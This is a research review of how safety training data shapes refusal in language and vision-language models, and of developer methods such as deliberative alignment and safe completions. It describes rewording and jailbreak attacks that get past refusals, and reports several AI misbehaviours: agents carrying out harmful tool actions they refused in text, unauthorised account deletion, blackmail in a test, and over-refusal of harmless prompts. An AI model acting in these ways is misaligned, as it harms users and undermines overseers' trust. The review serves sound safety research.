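Nguyen and colleagues copied hidden states from one prompt's run into another's to find which parts of the model affect its tendency to refuse. In Llama, after supervised fine-tuning, the part with the largest effect was one attention head, a component that moves information between words. When the training included reasoning, it was one of the blocks that process each word separately. In Gemma, both supervised fine-tuning and preference training spread refusal fairly evenly over the parts they examined. Other researchers they cite have traced safety to 50 attention heads, 5% of neurons, or even a single neuron. Since the answer depends on the model and the training method, Li and Kim's 1.3% is unlikely to hold for safety training in general.

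The overlap between refusal and general knowledge also varied, with the two entangled in the supervised Llama model but apparently not in the supervised Gemma model. When the researchers pushed the Llama model's hidden states towards refusal, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to zero with a stronger push. The same kind of push left the Gemma model's score between 53% and 55%.

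The measurements are somewhat noisy. When the same Gemma model was run twice under the same conditions, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run but complied with them in the other. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

### Where the sense of harm came from

The interventions in these studies show what a trained model uses when it refuses, but not which stage of training produced it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and regard the claim that safety training changes outputs more than internal representations as a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled explanation.

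Zhao and colleagues studied chat models, so the harm signal they found could come from pretraining, earlier safety training or both. They raise this question but don't answer it. The signal remains after harmful fine-tuning, so it can exist without refusals, but it could still have developed during the original safety training.

Nguyen and colleagues started from base models, which makes their evidence more relevant. In nearly all their trained models, hidden states in the first layer already affected refusal, which they take as a sign that concepts of harm come from pretraining. But the first layer holds little more than the words of the prompt, so an effect there shows that the words influence the decision without showing when the model learned what they imply. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison by Du and colleagues (2025), who found that post-training changed the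 refusal direction but largely preserved the model's representations of knowledge.

Even a base model may have learned to refuse some prompts before safety fine-tuning. Before Nguyen and colleagues did any safety training, Qwen3 8B had an attack success rate of 33.3% on StrongREJECT, compared with 65.5% for Llama and 72.1% for Gemma. It also refused 17.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Gemma refused 0.4%. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining text included conversations in which an assistant refuses. If so, behavior attributed to pretraining could partly come from someone else's safety data.

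A better test would measure the harm signal in a base model and again after training. The harmful and harmless prompts used to measure it should be matched as closely as those of Son and colleagues, so that differences in topic aren't mistaken for a harm signal. Researchers could then train one copy of the model on refusals of harmful prompts and another on the same number of refusals of harmless ones. If the knowledge account is right, the signal should become more accurate only in the copy trained on harmful prompts. If the refusal-tendency account is right, the signal should stay much the same in both copies but have more influence on refusal.

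## Tests on requests unlike the training data

If safety fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to refuse requests it could already recognize as harmful, the model should also refuse harmful requests that look nothing like the training examples. If it has instead learned cues specific to the data, its refusals should fail when the wording, the kind of harm or the setting changes. In researchers' tests, refusals seem to carry over fairly well to new kinds of harm, but often fail when the wording changes or the model starts using tools.

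### Word cues in VLGuard

The vision-language dataset VLGuard contains a strong cue of this sort. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the words that open its questions. "What" opens more than 80% of the harmless questions, while "share" occurs only in harmful ones. Neither word has anything to do with danger, but a model can use either as a shortcut. VLGuard often pairs the same picture with a harmless and a harmful question, which stops the model from judging by the picture alone, but it doesn't match the phrasing of the two questions in the same way.

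LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained on VLGuard, answered almost none of the dataset's harmful test questions as written. Rewording each question once, while keeping its meaning, raised the attack success rate to 29%. Trying three rewordings of each question raised the rate above 50%, partly because the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of the three replies was unsafe. Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise, since paraphrases without the cue had little effect.

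The model also wrongly refused harmless questions, 4.48% of them as written and 91.76% after one rewording. One question it refused was "Share the drink type in the image". Before safety training, it refused 0.36% with either wording.

Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model trained on SPA-VL, a preference dataset in which many harmful questions also begin with "what". Rewording harmless questions to begin with "what" raised refusals from about 39% to 79%, so the model was not judging requests by their meaning alone. A word associated with helpful answers in one dataset can therefore trigger refusals after training on another.

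### Why other tests found almost no successful attacks

Wang and colleagues found attack success of 0.18% on MM-SafetyBench and 0% on FigStep after training the same model on VLGuard. Chen and colleagues got nearly the same results on both tests with the original questions, but not with reworded ones. Each cell below gives the rate with the original wording, then the rate after rewording. Chen and colleagues allowed three reworded attempts per attack and one per harmless question.

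| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Attack success, VLGuard | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Attack success, FigStep | Harmless VLGuard questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% → 90.27% | 48.81% → 91.27% | 62% → 86% | 0.36% → 0.36% |
| Trained on VLGuard | 0.23% → 54.98% | 0.60% → 48.81% | 0% → 20% | 4.48% → 91.76% |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.49% → 12.92% | 4.76% → 20.24% | 6% → 12% | 2.51% → 11.69% |
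| Unlearning, RMU | 1.29% → 10.18% | 2.98% → 17.26% | 4% → 10% | 1.25% → 7.56% |

Both sets of results can therefore be correct. A test with fixed questions measures whether the model refuses those phrasings, so an attack success rate near zero doesn't show whether it would refuse the same requests in other words. A standard machine-optimised attack also failed to expose the weakness, raising attack success on VLGuard only to 5.54%. But Chen and colleagues optimised the attack text on the original model with a single example, so a better-optimised attack might have succeeded more often.

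The word "mirage" is a slight overstatement. In a separate breakdown with one rewording, the VLGuard-trained model gave unsafe replies to about 25% of harmful questions, compared with 74% for the original model. It still explicitly refused 70% of them. Training had evidently taught the model to base its refusals on more than an opening word.

The models that Wang and colleagues trained on medical refusals support the same conclusion. They weren't trained on VLGuard's questions, so they can't have learned its word statistics, yet they refused most attacks on the same two tests. They might have learned other cues from the medical data. Running the rewording test on these models would show whether harmful training prompts make refusals more or less sensitive to wording.

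### Unlearning as an alternative

Chen and colleagues propose replacing refusal training with machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce certain content. One of their two methods, RMU, scrambles the hidden states that harmful material produces. Its loss on a harmful example x is

L = ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

where M(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden state is (3, 1) and the target c·v is (2, 7). The loss is (3 − 2)² + (1 − 7)² = 37, and training lowers it by moving the state towards the meaningless target. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary questions much as it was. The other method, NPO, makes the model less likely to respond to harmful inputs as it did before.

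Neither method trains the model to give a refusal, so the model is less likely to tie refusals to particular opening words. Both methods made it far less sensitive to rewording than ordinary training on VLGuard did, and RMU lowered accuracy on a general test of questions about pictures only slightly, from 78.53% to 77.04%.

After unlearning with RMU, 94% of replies to harmful questions were irrelevant and under 5% were refusals. If the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, the user would get an off-topic answer with no explanation. Unlearning still requires curated data, because both unlearning methods use VLGuard's harmful questions and RMU also needs harmful replies. RMU was less effective with less data, but with a tenth of it, reworded attacks succeeded 22.12% of the time, compared with 54.98% after ordinary safety training. The researchers tested only models with 7 and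 13 billion parameters.

### How much variety the prompts need

Varied wording should help if narrow wording creates shortcuts. Wu and colleagues tested this with TRIDENT by reducing one kind of variety at a time before training Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for harm. An attack counted as successful only if the reply got the highest score, so the success rates are lower than they would be under a looser standard.

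Two training sets were designed to have less varied vocabulary. One contained TRIDENT's prompts rewritten by a model in simpler words, and the other contained prompts selected because they resembled one another. Every training set had 3,000 examples. Averaged over seven tests, attack success was 27% without safety training, 19% with either of the less varied sets, and 12% with ordinary TRIDENT prompts. Prompts that share many words probably share topics too, so the selected set may also have covered fewer kinds of harm. The rewritten set is better evidence of vocabulary's effect, because the rewriting was meant to keep each prompt's intent.

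Varying the disguise made a larger difference. Wu and colleagues disguised the same underlying requests with one of two known jailbreak methods or with a mixture of six. Attack success averaged 37% without safety training, 24% and 20% after training on a single method, and 10% after training on the mixture. Training on one of the single methods cut attack success from 41% to 12% against its own kind of disguise but did not help against another kind, where attack success went from 44% to 49%. Models that learn to refuse requests in one phrasing, tense or language often comply with them in another.

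The mixture's success is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the mixture trained the model on the disguises used in those two tests. The result is a good reason to collect as many known disguises as possible, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a new one.

The choice of dataset mattered less for plain requests than for disguised ones. Wu and colleagues compared TRIDENT's disguised set with samples of 3,000 prompts from older collections. On HarmBench, two of the older collections reduced attack success to 1% and 2%, compared with 2% for TRIDENT. On a disguised version of AdvBench, attack success was 19% and 15% with the same two collections, compared with 9% for TRIDENT.

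### Kinds of harm left out of training

The knowledge account predicts that a model will stay unsafe on kinds of harm missing from its training data. Wu and colleagues trained one model on prompts from only two of TRIDENT's 14 harm domains and another on prompts from all 14. The two-domain model did slightly better than the 14-domain model on its own two domains and worse on the other 12, but it was safer in all 14 than the model without safety training. The test prompts also came from TRIDENT, so they probably resembled the training prompts in style even where the harm was new.

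In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to a different benchmark. They first trained the base model Mistral 7B on Alpaca to be helpful, without any safety examples. They then added 500 helpful and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm in the broad version, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the narrow versions. To keep one other category entirely unseen in each narrow version, they removed anything involving weapons from the harassment set and anything involving misinformation from the illegal set.

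The narrowly trained models were significantly safer than the starting model, both on HarmBench overall and on the categories removed from their training data. Zong and colleagues similarly found that a model trained without privacy examples still declined harmful privacy-related pictures. Five hundred examples about harassment can't teach a model much about weapons, so the model must have drawn on what it learned in pretraining.

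*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models produce different types of harmful reply through a shared mechanism. The researchers removed weights identified from one category of harm and tested the model on another, after excluding prompts that belonged to both. If the mechanism is shared, training against one kind of harm could reduce other kinds too.

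Del Pinal and colleagues suggest instead that the transfer occurs because training brings out a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They wrote the safe replies from four sets of principles, three based on ethical theories and one based on serving humans. Training on replies that gave consequentialist reasons changed more than the wording of refusals. The model also agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones, even when its safety data covered only one kind of harm.

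But a good score on HarmBench doesn't show that the model judged unfamiliar requests by those principles. Half of the training examples were safety examples, which may have made the model more likely to refuse requests in general. HarmBench has only harmful prompts, so a model like that would also score well. Testing it on harmless questions about weapons, such as how a museum should store antique rifles, would help show whether it was applying the principles or just refusing more often.

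### Harm that the words do not reveal

In most tests, the text of a request is enough to show that it is harmful. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, showed that this is true even of tests with pictures. They had a safety classifier judge image-text pairs from four such tests, both with the picture and from the text alone. In each test, the classifier judged less than 1% of the pairs to be harmful with the picture but not without it.

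This makes text-only safety training look better than it is. After such training, LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave safe replies to 96.4% of the questions from FigStep's collection, close to the 99.2% it reached after training on VLGuard. Zong and colleagues, however, had found text-only data almost useless on FigStep. The results probably differ because the original attack puts the harmful words only in the picture, while the example that Hu and colleagues print repeats them in the written question.

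Each of the 2,241 items in the VLSBench test pairs a picture with a neutral question that becomes harmful only in combination with the picture. In one, a user shows a suitcase that seems to hold contraband and asks about discreet ways to transport items. A reply counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes an adequate warning.

| Model | No added safety training | Text-only safety training | Training with images and text |
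|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 6.6% safe | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 8.7% safe | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% safe | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that training with images is better when the text doesn't reveal the harm. The table supports this, but the choice of model matters far more than the type of data. Text-only training gave Qwen2-VL a gain of 54 points, and images added another 11. LLaVA remained unsafe on most questions after either kind of training. A stronger model can apparently apply what it learns from text to pictures, if it understands the pictures well enough.

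Some of the safe replies may not reflect any understanding of the picture. On 200 of the questions, Qwen2-VL without added safety training gave safe replies 16% of the time with the picture and 29.5% of the time without it. Perhaps it declined to answer because the picture was missing.

*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using 455 questions that have no bad intent behind them but could lead to harm if answered carelessly. To give an invented example, if a user shows a cluttered kitchen with a towel next to a lit stove and asks how to fit more pans on the counter, a safe assistant should mention the towel.

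GPT-5.1 completely missed the risk in 34.5% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro in 29.7%. When the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious purpose, the figures fell to 1.5% and 3.5%. The models could therefore identify most of the dangers when the purpose was explicit. Giving GPT-5.1 a written safety policy for the relevant category also reduced its misses, to 7.7%. The researchers had kept questions that leading models got wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in normal use.

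Standard safety data helped little here. Wen and colleagues used preference training on BeaverTails-V, a version of BeaverTails with images. The share of cases in which the model missed the risk fell from 82.6% to 70.5% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but rose from 67.5% to 78.7% for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. In the newer model, 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities changed most were punctuation. This is unusually direct evidence for the style account, at least for this model and this kind of training.

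Their alternative rewards the model for using words that a safety policy would encourage. For each token a in a reply, it computes

r = log p(a | request, policy) − log p(a | request)

If "towel" has a probability of 0.3 with the policy in the prompt and 0.1 without it, its reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The method combines these rewards with a score for the whole reply, and reduced missed risks to 7.3% in the older model and 5.7% in the newer one. The training data also included 1,583 examples of hidden consequences, made in much the same way as the test. The older model missed 10.3% of risks when trained on those examples with only the whole-reply score. Most of that model's gain therefore didn't depend on the word-level reward, and the examples of the missing kind of harm may have contributed a good deal.

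### From chat to agents

Agents are models that act through tools, for example by sending emails or running code. In *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of AdvBench's harmful requests, but only 18.2% and 9.1% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test for agents. The two tests also contain different tasks, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the tools.

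Other studies more directly compare what models say with what they do. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in writing while carrying it out with a tool. This happened 219 times even when the models' instructions stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, a model acted unsafely on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models tested, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. In most cases, restoring the signal corrected only a minority of unsafe actions, so the weaker signal is only part of the problem.

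Yet refusals learned in text sometimes carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that fine-tuning on plain written refusals made three models less likely to use a tool for harmful requests, without impairing the harmless behaviour it tested. The rate of tool use on harmful requests fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B and 54.8 in Hermes 3, but only 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. A smaller Llama model also began to avoid harmless tool use. The researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between models could be partly due to chance.

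AgentAlign uses training data made for agents, based on 240 abstract sequences of actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. The researchers wrote the first few, had a language model suggest more and discarded the implausible ones. Language models then turned the remaining sequences into harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. The 18,749 training examples combine refusals of the harmful tasks with completed harmless ones. After training, Qwen2.5 7B refused 85.8% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, up from 21.6%, and 5.7% of the harmless ones, up from 0%.

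When trained without the harmful tasks, the model lost nearly all of this gain. This doesn't show whether it needed to learn about harmful actions, because removing those tasks also removed the refusals. An experiment that kept the refusals but attached them to harmless agent tasks, like the medical refusals for vision-language models, would be more informative. When the model was trained without the harmless tasks, its score on legitimate work fell from 64.2% to about 35%.

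Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong tool for much of this problem. A harmful text is harmful whoever reads it, but whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user has authorised. They write this condition as

R(a) = 1 if auth(a) ⊆ A, and 0 otherwise

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. Suppose a user asks two agents to delete old files from one folder. One uses a tool limited to that folder, and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both complete a harmless request, so a test that records only refusal or compliance gives them the same score. But R is 1 for the limited tool and 0 for the other. Refusing would have prevented the excess only by leaving the files undeleted.

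The argument is convincing as a criticism of refusal tests. Li and Zhao also claim that training can't make actions safe, because the model never sees what the user authorised. They propose that a separate program check every action against a list of permissions. They also cite a model trained to resist malicious instructions that deleted an account without authorisation in 78% of attacks, while the same model without that training refused.

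A check outside the model is sensible, but training may help too. Users often state limits in the request ("only this folder"), and developers can put permissions in the model's instructions, so a model could learn to compare an action with those limits and permissions. AgentAlign's results also show that refusal training works reasonably well for tasks that are malicious from the start.

### Further training on harmless data

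Refusals can also weaken when someone trains the model again, even on harmless data. For instance, Qi and colleagues found that teaching a chat model to summarise conversations made attacks more successful.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied when training on harmless examples weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests. Ordinary harmless examples did little damage. Refusals weakened substantially only when the model initially refused many of the harmless training prompts, so that training overrode those refusals, and when no simple surface feature let the model learn an exception for just those prompts.

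In one comparison, the model initially refused 91% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 94% in another. Attack success on AdvBench was 69% after training on the first dataset and 5% after training on the second, which had a surface feature the model could use. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the difference is very large. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases, so the 69% includes some replies that weren't seriously harmful.

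Refusals of harmless medical questions seemed to follow the same pattern. A model appears to learn the narrowest rule that fits its examples, and its general readiness to refuse changes only when no narrow rule fits. Such shortcuts make safety training brittle, but they can also limit the damage from later training.

The result matters for attempts to reduce over-refusal, because training a model to answer harmless prompts it refuses also overrides refusals. Adding refusals of harmful prompts to the training data probably limits this side effect, but the matched examples of Xue and colleagues, which targeted refusal triggers, still reduced safety somewhat. The damage from ordinary fine-tuning can be easy to repair, since a single safe example was enough in one chat model, but a developer has to retest the model to notice the damage.

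## What developers of deployed models train on

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the training data at a time, usually in small open models. Companies that release widely used models mostly report on finished systems, in which the model, data and training method have all changed since the last version. These reports show which data developers find worth paying for, but they seldom isolate the data's effect. They suggest that developers have moved towards richer data. OpenAI and Anthropic now train models on written policies and on explanations of why a reply is right, though OpenAI's methods still need harmful prompts.

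### Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers tested how the amount of safety data affects a chat model. They trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The smallest addition was about 1,000 examples, or 0.1% of the mixture, and the largest made up 10%. Safety scores improved a great deal as the safety data increased, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

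False refusals became more common as safety data was added, but they were still rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all of the data. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

The experiment is unusually large, but Meta scored the replies with its own reward models, the same ones that guide its reinforcement learning. A version of the model could have scored better partly by learning to write replies that those reward models rate highly. The number of safety examples and their share of the data also rose together, as in the later studies by Bianchi and Pham and their colleagues.

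Meta also had more than 350 people attack successive versions of the model, and used what they found as further training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

The testers noticed that early versions of the model often gave harmful answers without comment. Slightly later versions first said the content was inappropriate and then supplied it anyway, and the latest versions had stopped doing this. So for a while the model could label a request as bad without declining it, as we would expect if the refusal-tendency account is right. But this is an anecdote, and the model may have learned the disapproving remark from its safety data.

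Some of Llama 2's safe replies came from context distillation. Meta put an instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before a harmful prompt and let the model write a reply. It then removed the instruction and trained the model to give the same reply without it.

The model generated the new replies, so nobody had to write them by hand. Instructions tailored to the type of risk worked better than a general one. But when the original reply was already good, the instruction could make the new one vaguer, so Meta kept a new reply only if its reward model scored it higher than the original.

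*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, reports scores after each stage of training. Its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 87.7 on six safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 85.5 after preference training and 86.7 after reinforcement learning. On these tests, the supervised stage was enough to reach the final level of safety. Hermes 3, which another developer built on the same Llama base model, averaged 65.8, so a model's safety depends heavily on how developers train it after pretraining. Neither comparison shows which training examples were responsible for the scores.

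### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to learn the text of its safety policies. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which extends the idea behind context distillation.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then takes prompts sorted by safety category and adds to each one the policy for its category. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model to reproduce both the chain of thought and the answer.

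Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. With the privacy policy in its prompt, the model reasons that the policy forbids help with covert monitoring but allows general advice about trust, and it answers accordingly. During fine-tuning, the policy is removed from the prompt, but the target text still refers to it. The model can predict that text well only if it has learned what the policy contains. In the last step, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers approved by a judge that reads the policy.

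OpenAI justifies this by arguing that ordinary safety data force a model to "reverse engineer" the rules from examples. This is close to the knowledge account, but the missing knowledge is of OpenAI's own rules. A model might recognise from pretraining that secretly reading someone's messages is wrong, yet it couldn't know exactly where OpenAI draws the line on privacy advice.

The final answers can still be plain. In an example OpenAI published, a user disguised a request with a simple letter-substitution code. The model decoded it, inferred that the user wanted to hide a payment from the police, compared this with the policy and replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." The detail in the training data is in the reasoning, which the user normally doesn't see in full.

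OpenAI (2024) published a report on o1's safety tests, called a system card, when it released the model. The report gives figures comparing o1 and an earlier preview version with GPT-4o, which doesn't write out a chain of thought before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder internal test: safe replies | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real chats: safe replies | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98% |
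| XSTest: harmless questions answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94% |
| Requests with pictures: safe replies | 99% | – | 96% |
| Requests with pictures: harmless ones answered | 48% | – | 96% |

The o1 models were safer on the two text tests and refused fewer harmless questions. On prompts with pictures, o1 gave slightly more unsafe replies but answered twice as many harmless requests. OpenAI also reports that o1 was much more resistant to jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, counting only the most successful tenth of the methods for each prompt.

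These comparisons can't separate the effect of the policies from that of reasoning. GPT-4o differs from o1 in much more than its safety data, and any model that reasons before replying has a better chance of noticing a disguised request. o1-preview, from the same family, did better than o1 on XSTest, so other changes between versions clearly affect the results too. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the method, adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed against models that don't reason about policies. New attacks aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

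Studies of open models offer somewhat cleaner comparisons. *PolicyAlign* (2026) compared training based on a written policy with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples. Both increased over-refusal in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which answered 94.4% of XSTest's harmless questions before either kind of training, 88.8% after policy-based training and 81.6% after supervised fine-tuning. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 53.4 to 40.4 after supervised fine-tuning but rose to 54.2 after policy-based training. With the policy-based method, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 0% for all three models tested.

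A policy may not be the best training material either. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that it is hard to balance safety and helpfulness in open models with either supervised fine-tuning or deliberative alignment. It adds example cases to the reasoning and trains with reinforcement learning, and reports better safety and less over-refusal with only a few hundred samples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after deliberative alignment to the base model, so learning the policy evidently doesn't replace everything the model learned earlier.

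### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment originally taught the model to choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. The new method evaluates the reply itself rather than whether the user means harm.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests to o3, an earlier reasoning model, for the same calculations needed to ignite pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model supplied the numbers when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", though the information would have been equally dangerous either way. So a large deployed model that had learned to reason about safety policies was still sensitive to wording, much like the small models trained on VLGuard.

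In the supervised stage of the new method, the model learns to choose among three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without usable details, or a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

r = h · s

With invented scores for the pyrotechnics question, full instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the numbers but refers the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The last two replies would score the same under a reward for refusing correctly.

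OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy depended largely on whether the user asked for instructions, while the new one depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now describe broadly how car thieves operate, but may not give a usable procedure. It should still refuse if the user openly states an intention to hurt someone.

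Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which most company reports lack. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the amount of safety training and the rest of the recipe the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intention was unclear and about as safe on plainly harmless or malicious requests. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored over one point higher for helpfulness than the other version's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

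The helpfulness scale accounts for some of that gain. It gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3, which is close to what the new training rewards. But human reviewers, who saw neither OpenAI's policy nor the models' names, also favoured the safe-completion version on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal version's more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest.

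The safe-completion version's unsafe replies also tended to be less dangerous. It received the worst safety rating from reviewers a third less often than the refusal version did. It failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intentions and by 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks, the share with moderate or high potential for harm was 14.7% for GPT-5 and 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in almost every way, so the smaller gains in the controlled pair are better evidence of what the training method adds.

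The controlled pair shows that changing what counts as a good reply can make a model much more useful without making it less safe overall. This agrees with Kim and Kim's results for request-specific rationales. The comparison doesn't test whether a company could do without harmful prompts, since both versions were presumably trained on them. The result also makes the knowledge account more plausible for borderline requests, because a model needs more than a general readiness to refuse to judge how much detail about car theft is too much.

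### Anthropic's constitution and training on reasons

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic is also moving away from training its Claude models to follow a simple list of principles. The replacement, published on 21 January 2026, is a long document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". Most of it concerns character and judgement in general, so it is much broader than a policy on harmful requests.

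Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) tested the value of including explanations in training data. In one test, a model had the opportunity to blackmail someone. According to a summary of the work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, the model initially did so in 22% of cases. Training on examples of good behaviour lowered the rate to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same examples lowered it to 3%.

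In another comparison, Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which users described ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 84 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. Anthropic concludes that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, that teaching the principles behind them can work better, and that doing both appears to work best.

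This is the most direct evidence from a leading developer that adding reasons to examples improves training. But it concerns what a model does on its own initiative, and refusing a user's harmful request may be easier to learn from examples alone. The replies with deliberation are also longer, so some of their advantage could come from training on more text. The advice result is harder to explain that way, because the more successful dataset was 28 times smaller.

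Examples alone may not teach a model the intended rule, because several rules can fit the same examples. A model trained on conversations in which an assistant declines to track someone's phone could learn to protect privacy, obey the law or avoid questions about phones. To address this, Anthropic has proposed adding a stage called model spec midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss the developer's specification of good behaviour and the reasons for it. It then trains on demonstrations as usual.

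The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents in these experiments had to explain that a behaviour follows from a value, not just mention both. It also reports that specifications explaining the values behind their rules carried over to new situations better than lists of rules, which the models tended to reinterpret. Both findings concern the content of the documents, so they are hard to reconcile with a pure style account, at least for this broader kind of good behaviour.

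### Safety data in pretraining

Some researchers also add safety data to pretraining. The main published experiments come from university groups working with small models, so they show what the approach can do but not whether companies currently use it.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages in an educational form. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a dataset of conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, explains the harm and, where possible, suggests an alternative. To vary the format, the researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher". They also rewrote these conversations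 as articles, which they call moral education data.

Maini and colleagues then gave all the models the same instruction tuning, which included refusals from WildJailbreak and a similar dataset. After that, nearly all attacks failed, whatever the pretraining data. Differences between the models appeared only when the researchers trained them further on harmless school maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after training on maths |
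|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with RefuseWeb | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education data | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text from the pretraining data made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't learn how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. If they are right, fine-tuning on refusals depends on what a model learned about harm in pretraining, as the refusal-tendency account assumes. But filtering also narrowed the range of text the model trained on, and the difference in safety was a modest five percentage points.

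In Maini and colleagues' figures, RefuseWeb lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points and moral education by 5.1, although they write that moral education brought the largest gain. They added the datasets one after another, so the order may have affected these gains. The moral education articles also came from the RefuseWeb conversations, and repeating that material in any form might have helped.

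The last component was a special marker that the researchers inserted at random points in harmful text. During generation, the model could then avoid continuations that made the marker likely. This lowered the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during instruction tuning.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) argued that safe data can't be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. The paper demonstrated this with an artificial world of compounds and their effects. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. A model trained without any harmful statements still gave the harmful answers in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the start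 of the reply. Removing every mention of dangerous effects from the training data almost eliminated these answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

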